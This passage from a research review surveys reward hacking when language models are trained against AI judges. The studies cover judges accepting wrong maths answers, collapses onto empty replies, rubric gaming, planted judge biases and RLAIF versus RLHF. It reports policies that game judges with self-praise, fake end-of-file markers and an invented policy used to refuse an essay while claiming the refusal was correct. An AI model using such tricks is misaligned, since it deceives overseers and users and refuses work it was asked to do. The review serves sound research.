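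Qwen3-8B, a judge nearly five times larger, cut the gap to 38 points on the same programs. For some models, the wording of the judge's instructions mattered even more than size. Llama-3.1-8B understated the pass rate of its chosen programs by 11 points under a strict prompt and overstated it by 72 points under a lenient one.

### Twelve pairings of judge and policy

In most of Zhou's runs the policy was its own judge, so a weak judge always came with an equally weak policy. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, separated the judge's strength from the policy's. Exploitation might depend on how far the judge is ahead of the policy, or on how good the judge is regardless of the policy.

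Wang trained two small Qwen2.5 policies, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, on grade-school maths. They initially solved 33 and 61 percent of 200 held-out problems. Wang tested 12 pairings of these policies with eight judges, which came from three model families and had 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. Each judge read a problem and a solution, without the answer key, and judged whether the final answer was correct. The reward came from the probabilities the judge gave to "Yes" and "No". The judge graded 9,600 to 16,000 answers per run, and there was no penalty for drifting from the starting policy.

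Acceptance of the held-out answers rose in all 11 pairings where Wang recorded it, but accuracy did not rise with it. The largest average accuracy gain at any checkpoint was 3.7 points, about the size of the sampling error on 200 problems. With a 3-billion-parameter Qwen judge, acceptance of the smaller policy's answers rose from 57 to 91 percent while accuracy fell from 33 to 25 percent. With a 1-billion-parameter OLMo judge, acceptance reached 100 percent and accuracy fell to 2 percent. With the best judge, Qwen2.5-7B, acceptance of the smaller policy's answers rose from 47 to 58 percent and accuracy stayed at 33 percent.

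Most of the accepted wrong answers were fluent solutions with an ordinary mistake. In one, the policy correctly worked out that Randy drew 5 pictures, Peter 8 and Quincy 28, but added them up to 31 instead of 41. The 7-billion-parameter judge scored it 0.82 out of 1. Of the 220 accepted wrong answers that Wang examined, 127 used the wrong plan, 54 had an arithmetic slip and 28 misread a quantity.

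Checking the training answers against a key could also have misled a developer. The answers' accuracy rose in 11 of the 12 pairings, for example from 24 to 39 percent for the smaller policy under the 3-billion-parameter Qwen judge. But training draws answers at random from the policy's distribution, and the policy had mostly become more likely to give the answer it already favoured. In the four pairings where Wang tested only the policy's favoured answer to each held-out problem, accuracy did not detectably improve.

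Wang also trained both policies with true rewards as a control. The larger policy's accuracy rose from 61 to 65 percent on the 200 problems. When remeasured on 500 problems, the gain was 5.4 points, with a 95 percent interval from 1.3 to 9.6. The judge's reward therefore explains why this policy did not improve when trained on it. The smaller policy gained only 2.2 points with true rewards, which could be chance, so its flat accuracy under the better judges may reflect the short training. Short training does not explain its steep falls under the weaker judges, because its accuracy did not fall with true rewards, ending at 32 percent.

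### Better judges were fooled less deeply

To compare judges with different starting errors, Wang measured how much of each judge's remaining resistance training wore away. For each pairing, a score threshold was chosen so that the judge accepted 80 percent of right answers at the start. If FPR₀ is the share of wrong answers above that threshold before training and FPR the share later, the *fooled fraction* is

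h = (FPR − FPR₀) / (1 − FPR₀)

The measure h is 0 if the judge accepts no more wrong answers than before and 1 if it accepts all of them. Under the 3-billion-parameter Qwen judge, the share of the smaller policy's wrong answers that were accepted rose from 0.27 to 0.86. That is a rise of 0.59 out of a possible 0.73, so h was about 0.8.

Within each model family, the larger judge was fooled less. For the smaller policy, h settled at 0.98 with the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen judge, 0.82 with the 3-billion one and 0.37 with the 7-billion one. This pattern did not hold across families, as h ended at 0.67 with Llama's 8-billion-parameter judge and 0.85 with OLMo's 7-billion one.

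A better predictor of the final h was how often the judge, before training, scored a random right answer above a random wrong one. Across the 12 pairings, the rank correlation between the two was −0.69 (95 percent interval −0.94 to −0.14). That interval is probably too narrow because the pairings share judges and policies.

The judge's size relative to the policy explained less. The 3-billion-parameter Qwen judge had 6.3 times as many parameters as the smaller policy, and the 7-billion one had 4.9 times as many as the larger policy. If this ratio determined how quickly a judge was fooled, the 3-billion judge should have lasted at least as long as the 7-billion one. Instead it was half fooled (h = 0.5) after about 26 steps, compared with 90 for the 7-billion judge. Twelve pairings were too few to separate the two explanations statistically. Only one judge was smaller than its policy, and it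 solved the problems about as well as the policy did, so the experiment provides little evidence about judges that are clearly weaker than the model they grade.

### Collapses

The policies in these experiments mostly still produced attempted solutions, but in other runs they stopped doing so. In the collapse that Zhao and colleagues reported, the policy's replies shrank to fewer than 30 tokens (word pieces) and its divergence from the starting model rose sharply. According to Gupta and Joshi, 94 percent of its outputs consisted of the opening phrase "Thought Process:" with no solution after it.

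In separate tests, the judge, Qwen2.5-72B, accepted that phrase as a correct reply to between 67 and 91 percent of questions, depending on the question set, even though its prompt included the correct answer. A policy that solves a smaller share of problems than this gets more reward by giving up. Removing the question from the judge's prompt, so that it only compared the reply with the reference answer, cut its average acceptance of empty replies from 88 percent to zero on grade-school maths. It still accepted half of them on open-domain questions, where a judge often needs to see the question.

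Gupta and Joshi also describe an experiment by Li, Wu and Liu, *AdvJudge-Zero* (2025), in which 5 of 10 runs on competition maths collapsed within about 170 training steps, mostly onto empty answers. Fine-tuning the judge on the replies it had wrongly accepted prevented the collapses, but a new search still found short texts that the fine-tuned judge accepted 9 to 31 percent of the time. Gupta and Joshi cite another study in which a policy's accuracy on grade-school maths fell from 71 to 31 percent when a model trained to score the steps of a solution supplied the reward for the whole answer.

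A collapse does more damage than the fluent mistakes in Zhou's and Wang's runs, but it is much easier to notice. Anyone who read ten outputs would see it, while finding the fluent mistakes would require redoing the calculations.

### Runs in which the judge's reward helped

Training on an AI judge's verdicts has also improved models on checkable tasks. In *Self Rewarding Self Improving*, Simonds, Lopez and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen 2.5 7B on Countdown, a puzzle in which a player combines given numbers to reach a target. For example, a player given 2, 3, 5 and 7 can reach 19 with 7 × 3 − 2. A frozen copy of the starting model judged each answer and saw only the final expression, so the policy couldn't sway it with surrounding commentary.

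The researchers tried four versions of the judge's instructions. With the most explicit version, the policy improved by about 20 percent, the same as with a program that checked the arithmetic. With the other three, the judge rejected nearly all wrong answers at first, but then the policy found ways to fool it and the policy's true score suffered. All four versions looked fine early in training, and the researchers could tell which was safe because they had the checking program for comparison.

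On simple integrals, the judge accepted about 10 percent of wrong answers and rejected about 10 percent of right ones, and the policy kept improving even though false positives slowly increased. On harder integrals from a 2025 MIT student competition, a policy that judged itself reached 43 percent, which Simonds and colleagues report as an 8 percent improvement. Another policy, trained with GPT-4o as judge, rose from 50 to 67 percent. GPT-4o scored only 42 percent on the competition, so the judge was useful without being better at the task than the policy. These results are tentative because the competition exam has only 20 problems, the training questions were generated variants of them, and there was no comparison run with true rewards. The researchers also stopped the GPT-4o run because of its cost while scores were still rising, so it is unknown whether exploitation would have appeared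 later.

Aggarwal and colleagues report gains with a much larger judge. Their RLLM runs used a 32-billion-parameter judge that reasons before scoring to train a 1.7-billion-parameter policy. This policy did better on five maths benchmarks than policies trained with a rule-based checker or a conventional reward model, including when the judge had no reference answer. They found it essential to train the judge on the policy's own answers and to use a judge much more capable than the policy.

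In another of their experiments, the choice of judge made a large difference even though both judges had the answer key. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base on graduate-level problems whose answers are formulas, matrices or sets, and measured its average score on several maths and science benchmarks. The score rose from 13.3 to 31.8 when GPT-OSS-120B compared answers to the key, but fell to 9.5 when the judge was a 1.5-billion-parameter model built for such comparisons.

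On a test of 168 difficult comparisons, GPT-OSS-120B agreed with people 95 percent of the time and the small judge 83 percent. The two recognized right answers about equally often, but 17 percent of the answers that the small judge accepted were wrong, compared with 3 percent for GPT-OSS-120B. Zhao and colleagues found that the small judge accepts the phrase "Thought process:" alone as an answer to 87 percent of problems from AIME, a US high-school competition. The policy trained with this judge scored about 1 percent on AIME, down from more than 10 percent. The drop could mean that the policy collapsed, but Aggarwal and colleagues do not describe its answers.

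### What separates the successes from the failures

How hard an answer is for the judge to check seems to matter most. Checking a Countdown expression takes a few sums, and checking an integral means differentiating it, which is usually easier than integrating. But the surest way to check the answer to a word problem is to solve the problem again, and a judge that skips this can only go by how the solution looks. Wang's judges could not reason before judging, whereas the judge in RLLM worked through each comparison first.

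A judge's ordinary accuracy is a rough guide to whether training with it will improve a policy. In a test that Gupta and Joshi cite, judges with at most 81 percent accuracy left a policy worse than before training, and judges with at least 92 percent improved it. But Qwen2.5-72B, the judge in the collapse that Zhao and colleagues reported, scored 94 percent on VerifyBench, a benchmark for judges that are given the answer key.

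Wang's finding about the judge's lead and Aggarwal and colleagues' advice to use a judge well ahead of the policy both fit the view that the judge's own ability to tell right answers from wrong ones matters most, though they may seem to conflict. For a given policy, a judge with a bigger lead is also a better judge. The GPT-4o run also fits this view.

The policy's starting accuracy also limits how far the judge's acceptance rate can rise above the policy's true accuracy. Today's strongest models solve nearly all grade-school problems, so almost no gap is possible on them. Developers train these models on harder problems, where more of the answers are wrong and a larger gap is possible.

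All of this evidence comes from small models. Wang's policies had at most 1.5 billion parameters and Zhou's at most 14 billion. In Gupta and Joshi's survey, 44 of the 46 studies that train a policy use a Qwen model, so some findings may be specific to that family. Small judges may also be easier to fool than the ones that large laboratories can run.

Zhou's largest gaps also depend on suppressed reasoning. The programming experiment produced a large gap with reasoning on, but it involved selection without training. None of Zhou's training runs combined free reasoning with low accuracy, as happens when a strong model works on problems at the edge of its ability.

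The table gives the main results in percent, before and after optimization. The scores in the last column come from different tests, so only the changes within a row are comparable.

| Experiment | Policy and task | Source of the reward | Judge's acceptance | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou | Qwen3-4B, grade-school maths, no reasoning | Itself, no key | 72 → 94 | 21 → 20 |
| Zhou | Gemma-3-12B, same task, five runs | Itself, no key | 65 → 81–86 in three runs, 60–64 in two | 24 → 23–25 |
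| Zhou | Qwen3-1.7B, programming, best of 16 | Itself, no key | 47 → 88 | 27 → 29 |
| Wang | Qwen2.5-0.5B, grade-school maths | Qwen2.5-3B, no key | 57 → 91 | 33 → 25 |
| Wang | Qwen2.5-1.5B, grade-school maths | Qwen2.5-7B, no key | 66 → 78 | 61 → 61 |
| Wang | Qwen2.5-1.5B, grade-school maths | Answer key | No judge | 61 → 65 |
| Zhao and colleagues | Questions with reference answers | Qwen2.5-72B with key | Not reported | Collapse: 94 percent of outputs were one phrase |
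| Simonds and colleagues | Qwen 2.5 7B (distilled), integrals | GPT-4o, no key | Not reported | 50 → 67 |
| Aggarwal and colleagues | Qwen3-4B-Base, graduate-level problems | 1.5-billion-parameter judge with key | Not reported | 13.3 → 9.5 |
| Aggarwal and colleagues | Qwen3-4B-Base, graduate-level problems | GPT-OSS-120B with key | Not reported | 13.3 → 31.8 |

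## How much overoptimization has been measured on open-ended tasks?

Medical advice, essays and research reports have no answer key, so researchers can't measure overoptimization by counting a policy's correct answers. They instead score the answers with a substitute for the truth, which they call gold, as Gao and colleagues did with their 6-billion-parameter reward model. The usual substitutes are people, a panel of strong models, or one model stronger than the training judge. Each is useful only to the extent that its mistakes differ from the training judge's. If both overrate the same answers, the gold score rises with the reward even though the policy hasn't improved.

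### Stock reassurance in Constitutional AI

Constitutional AI (Bai et al., 2022) reports an early example. Its overtrained policies put the same comforting phrases, such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for", into their replies to most hostile prompts. When asked whether white people are superior to other races, one model correctly answered no, then assured the user of their worth and offered to listen if they wanted to talk.

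The researchers tried several remedies. They rewrote some principles so the feedback model would avoid choosing accusatory or overreacting replies. They also drew one of the 16 principles at random for each comparison, which made the preference model's scores more robust than using one principle throughout. They used soft labels and, when the feedback model reasoned first, limited its probabilities to between 40 and 60 percent. A looser limit of 20 to 80 percent helped only slightly.

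The preference model's loss function may explain why such a tight limit would help. The loss on a label of 0.99 is lowest when the two scores are 4.6 points apart, and the loss on a label of 0.6 is lowest when they are 0.4 points apart. With the limit, no single AI comparison can push the preference model to score one reply far above another, so the policy has less to gain from extreme replies. But Bai and colleagues judged all these remedies only by reading the replies, so they did not measure how large the original problem was or how much each remedy reduced it.

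Bai and colleagues did use people as gold when they compared their models for helpfulness and harmlessness, and the results show that human gold depends on the instructions people get. They had also trained a model on human harmlessness labels for comparison, and crowdworkers rated it less harmless in the later stages of its training. Bai and colleagues suspect that it was becoming more evasive. The original labelers had tended to reward evasive replies, but the crowdworkers who judged the models were told to prefer replies that engaged with the question and explained any objection. Part of the decline may therefore reflect a change in what people were asked to value.

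### Checking one judge's credits with a panel

Mahmoud and colleagues measured overoptimization in rubric-based training with a panel of three models as the gold grader. They had also used this panel to compare candidate judges. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct four times, with a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) and a strong judge (GPT-OSS-120B) in each of two subjects, medicine and science. Within each subject, the two runs differed only in the judge. Every 25 steps, the policy answered the same 300 test prompts, and the training judge and the panel graded the answers against the same rubrics. The panel's grades had no effect on training.

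A rising reward can combine real improvement with exploitation. To separate the two, the researchers looked only at criteria that the policy had just begun to satisfy in the training judge's view. Let Nₖ be 1 if the judge credits criterion k now but did not credit it at the previous checkpoint, and let Uₖ be 1 if all three panel members reject it. The *exploitation rate* is

Σ wₖNₖUₖ / Σ wₖNₖ

where wₖ is the criterion's weight and the sums cover every criterion for all 300 prompts. A rate of 0.4 means that 40 percent of the newly credited weight went to criteria that the whole panel rejected.

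Under the weak judge, the exploitation rate rose from 39 to 65 percent in medicine and from 63 to 75 percent in science. Under the strong judge, it stayed between 15 and 21 percent in medicine and between 19 and 28 percent in science, with no upward trend. In the medical run, the weak judge's reward kept rising until the end or close to it, while the panel's reward for the same policy rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250 and was 0.36 at step 450. Policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters earned more from the panel, but their exploitation rates under the weak judge also started near 39 percent and rose by about 25 points.

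The rate is a share of new credits, so it can rise because false credits become more common or because the policy runs out of genuine improvements. To see whether quality fell, the researchers tested the medical policies on 1,000 conversations from HealthBench, with GPT-4.1 as the grader. The untrained model scored 21.4 percent. The policy trained with the weak judge peaked at 29.3 percent at step 200 and slipped to 27.7 percent by step 450, losing about a fifth of its gain. The policy trained with the strong judge reached 31.9 percent at step 350 and scored 31.6 percent at step 450. Overtraining did some damage on this test, but both final policies still scored higher than the untrained model.

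The panel is a more convincing check on the weak judge than on the strong one. GPT-4o-mini, the weak judge, had a macro-F1 of 76.3 in medicine and 74.5 in science when measured against pass-or-fail marks from medical and science experts. GPT-OSS-120B, the strong judge, scored 80.2 and 80.1, about the same as the panel members. When the strong judge and the panel disagree, the panel may therefore be wrong, and some of the credits counted as incorrect in the strong-judge runs may have been deserved. Each of the four results comes from a single training run.

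### What the rubric leaves out

A judge can apply a rubric correctly and still reward worse answers if the rubric omits something important. Mahmoud and colleagues tested this on the medical policy trained with the strong judge. When the three panel models were given the rubric, they preferred the trained policy's answer to the untrained model's on 85.8 percent of prompts. Without the rubric, they preferred the untrained model's answer on 78.4 percent.

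The panel also rated each answer from 1 to 7 on several qualities without using the rubric. Training raised completeness by 1.07 points but lowered factual correctness by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91. Overall quality fell from 4.91 to 3.89. A stronger training judge reduced the decline in overall quality but did not eliminate it. The decline with the weak judge was about twice as large in medicine and about five times as large in science.

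The researchers trace this to what the rubrics reward. About 90 percent of the rubric weight went to criteria that reward the presence of something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a style of writing, and less than 9 percent went to criteria that penalize errors or unwanted content. It is much easier to list the facts a good answer should contain than all the ways it could be misleading or bloated. During training, the share of presence criteria that the answers met rose from 27.6 to 42.5 percent, while the share of the other criteria they met fell from 51.6 to 49.6 percent. The average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. Answers that met more presence criteria made more claims and more incorrect claims, although the proportion of incorrect claims hardly changed. These are correlations, and the researchers did not test whether different rubrics would have prevented the decline.

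The conclusion also depends on which gold standard is right. The instructions for the rubric-free comparison told the models to count false claims and to score a long answer with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate one. That is a reasonable standard for medical advice, but it is bound to count against a policy that has learned to write long answers. HealthBench tends to favor long answers, because about three-quarters of its weight goes to presence criteria, and the same trained policy gained about ten points on it. When the panel models compared answers to HealthBench questions without the rubric, they rated the trained policy slightly lower than the untrained model, at 4.41 against 4.64. Having people compare the same answers could help settle which gold standard is closer to what patients need.

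Gupta and Joshi similarly distinguish errors in the judge from errors in the rubric, and point out that a better judge fixes only the judge's errors. They also cite a study in which reversing the rubric's criteria cut a policy's score from 23.4 to 2.9, whereas leaving some criteria out lowered it only gradually.

### Preferences planted in a judge

Natural judges have many biases at once, and nobody knows their true size. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, avoided this problem by planting one known bias at a time. In their test environment, called CHERRL, the reward is

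r = r_clean + 0.5 · b

where r_clean is an ordinary rubric score and b is 1 if a second judge detects the planted feature and 0 if not. The clean score serves as gold. It comes from a judge with flaws of its own, but the researchers know exactly how much of the reward comes from the planted bias.

They trained Qwen3-4B on instruction-following tasks and on HealthBench, with Qwen3.5-27B as both the biased and the clean judge. The planted biases favoured certain words, a particular layout, phrases of blessing, or praise of the answer within the answer. They defined the start of exploitation as the step by which both the gap between the biased and clean scores and the share of high-scoring answers with the planted feature had passed set thresholds. They tried 12 pairs of thresholds and took the most common starting step.

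The policy exploited the bias in six of the eight runs, starting between step 68 and step 478. The table shows these runs. The odds ratio compares how often the feature appeared in successful and unsuccessful answers during the first 60 steps. A value above 1 means the feature was more common in successful answers. The last column gives the trained model's score on a benchmark for the same kind of task (IFBench for instruction following).

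| Task | Planted preference | Odds ratio | Exploitation begins at step | Benchmark score, percent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction following | None | – | – | 33.3 |
| Instruction following | Certain words | 1.09 | 116 | 27.3 |
| Instruction following | Layout | 0.86 | 301 | 27.3 |
| Instruction following | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 | 23.7 |
| HealthBench | None | – | – | 47.4 |
| HealthBench | Blessings | 1.02 | 68 | 43.2 |
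| HealthBench | Certain words | 0.91 | 91 | 44.4 |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 | 36.1 |

On each task, the policy exploited a bias sooner when the favoured feature was correlated with good answers. Wang and colleagues suggest that training then reinforces the feature along with the good answers, so it becomes common before the bonus has much effect. Increasing or decreasing the bonus changed when the policy exploited each bias, but not the order in which it did so.

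Self-praise, the bias that took longest to exploit, did the most damage on both tasks. Answers containing it tended to be poor at the start, and the two models that learned it finished well below the untrained model's scores of 31.7 on instruction following and 42.8 on HealthBench. This fits the finding by Egashira and colleagues that a trigger does the most harm when the answers containing it are worse than the rest. A short trial run could easily end before such a bias becomes visible.

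The policy never exploited the bonus for blessings in instruction following or the bonus for layout on HealthBench. The researchers think that these features are rare in those tasks and that the policy might have found them with longer training. Once exploitation began, the favoured feature usually spread quickly, rising by at least 40 percent within 100 steps. The layout spread more slowly, possibly because Qwen3-4B had trouble producing it. When asked directly, the model produced the layout 66 percent of the time and each of the other three features at least 95 percent of the time.

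The damage did not show up on some general benchmarks. On Arena-Hard, which uses a language model to compare answers, the instruction-following model that had learned self-praise scored 10.5 percent, while the model trained without a planted bias scored 8.5 percent. The researchers suspect that the benchmark's judge also favors some of the habits the policy had learned.

### Grading on a changing part of the rubric

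In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) measured overoptimization on questions from outside the training data. They trained Qwen3 models of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters on medical and science rubrics, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, the policy answered questions from a separate benchmark, and both GPT-4o-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded the answers. Claude was the gold judge, but it costs at least 20 times as much per token as GPT-4o-mini, so they could afford it only for these periodic checks.

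In the medical run with the 8-billion-parameter model, the gold score peaked at 31.2 percent around step 240 and then declined, while GPT-4o-mini's score rose to 72 percent. The gap between them widened from 29 to 44 points. The gold score peaked at about the same time in the weak-judge run of Mahmoud and colleagues, which used the same judge and collection of medical rubrics. In the science run, the gold score fell about 22 points from its peak by step 600. By then, GPT-4o-mini was accepting 89.5 percent of the criteria and Claude 46.0 percent. Late in the run, every answer reached the length limit, and many consisted largely of repeated headings and placeholder lists.

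Yang and colleagues argue that a fixed bias in the gold judge cannot explain this pattern. A gold judge that is always five points too harsh would lower the whole curve but would not make it fall while the training judge's score rises. They acknowledge that the argument doesn't cover a gold judge whose errors change as the policy changes.

Their remedy is to leave a random subset of each rubric's criteria, typically 30 to 50 percent, out of the reward at every step. All 16 answers to a prompt are scored on the same remaining criteria, so their scores stay comparable. A stock phrase that satisfies "well organized" then raises the reward only on steps that use that criterion. The judge still marks the full rubric in one call, so the method requires no extra judging.

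Suppose two answers each lead their group by 5 points on the full rubric, one on a single 5-point criterion and the other on five 1-point criteria. If each criterion has a one-half chance of being dropped, both leads average 2.5 points. The first lead is either 5 or 0, with a standard deviation of 2.5, while the second has a standard deviation of about 1.1. Dropout therefore makes the learning signal noisier for answers that rely on one criterion, but it doesn't change the average signal, and random noise usually slows learning without changing what the model eventually learns. Yang and colleagues treat the noise argument as an intuition, not an established explanation.

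Dropout improved the 8-billion-parameter model's average gold score over steps 400 to 600 from 50.4 to 57.4 percent in science and from 28.2 to 30.1 percent in medicine. The training reward hardly changed. The policies still deteriorated, but more slowly. With half the criteria dropped, the science policy lost 16.4 points from its peak, compared with 21.5 without dropout. In runs extended to two full passes through the data, the policies trained with dropout stayed ahead, which is evidence that dropout does more than postpone the same decline.

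Stopping early would have worked better than dropout for anyone with access to the gold judge. Without dropout, the science policy's best checkpoint scored 67.5 percent, ten points above the average late in training with dropout. Dropout is more useful to a developer who can't tell when the policy has passed its peak.

Other ways of changing the rubric gave mixed results. Dropping 60 percent of the criteria did slightly worse in medicine than dropping none, and so did giving more weight to the criteria that best separated the answers in a group. A variant called Block Dropout removes similar criteria together. If three criteria cover the same thing and each has an independent 50 percent chance of being dropped, all three disappear only 12.5 percent of the time, while dropping them as a block removes all three 50 percent of the time. Block Dropout scored 0.8 to 2.8 points higher than ordinary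 dropout across two subjects and three model sizes.

The smaller gains may be chance, because nearly every setting had only one run. The 4-billion-parameter medical model was the exception. Its two runs with ordinary dropout scored 26.2 and 23.1 percent, and its run without dropout scored 23.2 percent. Block Dropout's 2.8-point advantage comes from the later pair of runs, and ordinary dropout was 1.1 points ahead in the earlier pair. The seven-point gain in science is harder to attribute to chance, although it also comes from single runs.

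### A gold judge that was fooled too

Judges that reason before scoring are usually more accurate, so using them seems an obvious way to reduce overoptimization. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with GPT-OSS-120B, which Mahmoud and colleagues used as their strong training judge, as the gold judge. GPT-OSS-120B scored about 164,000 answers from 0 to 9, and Liu, Yu and colleagues trained smaller Qwen3 judges to reproduce its scores. Some of these judges gave a score immediately. Others reasoned first, having learned to imitate GPT-OSS-120B's written reasoning and then practised predicting its scores through reinforcement learning. Each judge then supplied the reward for up to 1,200 steps of policy training.

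Every policy trained with a judge that did not reason was overoptimized by the end of training. The training judge gave nearly all of them close to the maximum score, while the gold judge's score fell. Larger judges, up to 14 billion parameters, delayed the decline but did not prevent it. Neither a drift penalty nor rubrics written by the gold judge prevented it either.

With reasoning judges of 4 and 8 billion parameters, the gold score kept rising, slowly for 700 to 1,000 steps and then sharply. Accuracy on a fixed test would not have predicted the difference, because the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge agreed with the gold judge slightly less than the 14-billion-parameter non-reasoning judge did (85.9 against 87.8 out of 100).

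Liu and colleagues then read the answers of a Llama-3.1-8B model trained with the smaller reasoning judge. Asked for a 350-word essay on habits that lead to success, the model refused, claiming that the platform's policy forbade writing essays. It then wrote a marker for the end of its response, followed by a note praising the refusal as correct and an invented policy that banned this exact request. All 100 answers they inspected used the same strategy. GPT-OSS-120B treated the invented policy as real, judged the refusal appropriate and gave the essay answer a 9.

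This trick worked on the gold judge partly because the judge reads the policy's answer in the same stream of text as the user's request and its own instructions. It had no separate source for the rules the assistant had to follow. The researchers had already added warnings about such tricks to the judge's instructions, and several further revisions didn't help.

How Liu and colleagues trained the reasoning judges probably mattered too. When they skipped the imitation stage and trained judges only to predict the gold scores, the policies fooled the training judge but not the gold judge. For the 4-billion-parameter judge, skipping that stage lowered agreement with the gold judge by less than a point. They conclude that an effective training judge needs access to the gold judge's reasoning. The result also suggests that a judge trained to imitate another model's reasoning can inherit its weaknesses,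 so an answer that fools the imitator is likely to fool the original.

Shared reasoning can't be the whole explanation, because the trick also worked on GPT-4.1, whose reasoning the training judge had not copied. On the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard, GPT-4.1 preferred the Llama policy's answers to those of Gemini 2.0 Flash 89.6 percent of the time. The policy has only 8 billion parameters and refused to write, yet it ranked above Gemini 2.5 and just below OpenAI's o3, which scored 92.4 percent. On the benchmark's harder prompts, the policy scored only 39.1 percent. Two other policies, trained from Qwen models, scored lower than the Llama policy, so the result may depend on the starting model. Both fooled judges date from 2025, and newer ones may be harder to fool.

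This case limits what we can conclude from the gold scores in the other experiments. When the gold score falls while the reward rises, as under GPT-4o-mini, a shared blind spot probably isn't the explanation. When both scores rise, the policy may have improved, or it may have learned to produce something both judges overrate. The steady results under the strong judge in Mahmoud and colleagues' medical runs are reassuring mainly because three models from different developers checked every credit.

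A policy can also mislead a judge while still answering the user. Liu and colleagues trained a Llama policy with a reasoning judge that compared pairs of answers. The policy learned to add false end-of-file markers, praise for its own work and extra requirements that its answer met. GPT-4.1 tended to treat those requirements as the user's and favoured the answer that met them. This policy scored 90.8 percent on creative writing and 86.2 percent on the harder prompts, close to o3 on both.

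## How does training against an AI judge differ from training against human raters?

During reinforcement learning in RLHF, a preference model scores the answers, as it did in Constitutional AI, although people often picture a person rewarding the good ones. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024) distinguishes three rewards that this picture merges. The *oracle reward* is what developers want, such as a correct answer. The *human reward* is the rating a person would give, often in a hurry. The *training reward* is a cheaper automatic estimate of the human reward, and it is the only one that changes the policy.

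RLHF and distilled RLAIF both train a policy against a preference model, and the policy can overoptimize against that model in either case. The difference is that humans label the pairs of answers the preference model learns from in RLHF, while an AI model labels them in distilled RLAIF.

### One consistent judge and many noisy raters

An experiment in *AlpacaFarm* (Dubois, Li and colleagues, 2023) helps separate the effects of noisy labels from those of biased ones. The team wanted to simulate human feedback so that researchers could study RLHF without paying crowdworkers. They fine-tuned LLaMA 7B, a small open model, on 10,000 example answers and had it write pairs of answers to another 10,000 instructions.

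Sixteen crowdworkers labeled such pairs. A single GPT-4 prompt, set to always give its most probable verdict, produced a second set of labels. Thirteen simulated annotators, which used three OpenAI models and a variety of prompts, produced a third, and the researchers flipped a quarter of those labels at random to imitate human inconsistency.

AlpacaFarm measures an annotator's inconsistency, which it calls variance, by how often one label differs from the majority of three others from the same source. Variance was 0.35 for people, 0.1 for the GPT-4 prompt and 0.43 for the simulated pool, which flips some labels at random. GPT-4 agreed with people 65 percent of the time, and people agreed with one another 66 percent of the time. By that measure a crowdworker and GPT-4 were about equally accurate, but the crowdworker's errors were mostly random, while GPT-4 mostly repeated the same ones.

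Dubois and colleagues then trained a preference model on each set of labels and optimized policies against it. They scored each policy by how often its answers beat those of Davinci003, an older OpenAI model. With human labels and with noisy simulated labels, the win rate rose and then fell while the proxy reward kept growing. With GPT-4's labels, the win rate kept rising.

Random errors in the labels seem to explain most of this difference. Overoptimization also appeared with the single GPT-4 prompt when the researchers flipped 25 percent of its labels, and it did not appear with the pool of 13 annotators when they left out the flips. A preference model can turn random labelling mistakes into consistent errors, so noisy labels give a policy more errors to exploit.

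In the GPT-4 run, the same GPT-4 prompt labelled the training pairs and scored the finished policies, so the result is limited evidence that a single consistent judge protects against overoptimization. The scores could show where the preference model had diverged from GPT-4, but any bias of GPT-4's own counted as quality. GPT-4 also scored best-of-1024 sampling well above reinforcement learning, while in the human runs reinforcement learning won, by 55 percent to 51.

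Dubois and colleagues also had people score policies trained on each kind of label, which is a fairer test of the judge.

| Policy | Wins against Davinci003, scored by people (percent) |
|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on human labels | 55 |
| Best-of-16 sampling on human labels | 51 |
| Reinforcement learning on the single GPT-4 prompt's labels | 50 |
| Before reinforcement learning | 44 |
| Reinforcement learning on noisy simulated labels | 43 |

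The test had 805 instructions, so each win rate has a standard error of about 1.8 points. The 5-point gap between human and GPT-4 labels is about two standard errors of the difference, so it is suggestive at best.

These figures are evidence against the claim that one judge is simply worse than many raters. Training on the consistent judge's labels improved the policy by 6 points, while training on labels from the varied but noisy pool of simulated annotators did not improve it. However, the experiment used only about 10,000 labels, which favours a consistent judge. More labels would reduce the harm from noise but not GPT-4's bias.

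The human labels gave better results despite their noise, perhaps because their average was closer to what the human scorers wanted. Part of that advantage comes from the setup, since the same pool of crowdworkers labelled the pairs and scored the policies. Any preferences they shared counted as quality, just as GPT-4's preferences did in the GPT-4 run.

### Trials with people as the final judges

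A trial at Google was more favourable to AI labels. In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) trained small PaLM 2 models to summarize Reddit posts, give helpful replies and give harmless replies. For each task, they trained one preference model on human labels and another on labels from a much larger PaLM 2 model. People alone then judged the trained policies.

People preferred the RLAIF policy's summaries to the untrained baseline's 71 percent of the time, and they preferred the RLHF policy's summaries to the baseline's 73 percent of the time. On helpfulness, the figures were 63 percent for RLAIF and 64 percent for RLHF. In direct comparisons with the RLHF policy, the RLAIF policy won 50 percent of the time on summaries and 52 percent on helpfulness, neither of which differs significantly from a tie. Both kinds of training made the answers longer, which can sway people, but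 both policies still beat the baseline after the researchers corrected for length.

People rated 88 percent of the RLAIF policy's replies harmless, compared with 76 percent for RLHF and 64 percent for the baseline. This is surprising, because the AI labels matched the human harmlessness labels on only about 70 percent of pairs. One possible reason is that these human labels were a poor guide to harmlessness. They came from Anthropic, whose early raters tended to reward evasive replies.

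Using a less accurate labeller also made little difference to how often people preferred the trained policy to the baseline. The large labeller agreed with people on 78 percent of summary pairs, and the smallest on only 62.7 percent. People preferred the policy trained on the small labeller's labels to the baseline 68 percent of the time, not significantly less than the 71 percent for the large labeller's policy. When the small model scored answers directly during training, people preferred the resulting policy to the one trained through a preference model 60 percent of the time. Lee and colleagues suspect that the preference model loses some of the judge's information and becomes outdated as the policy changes.

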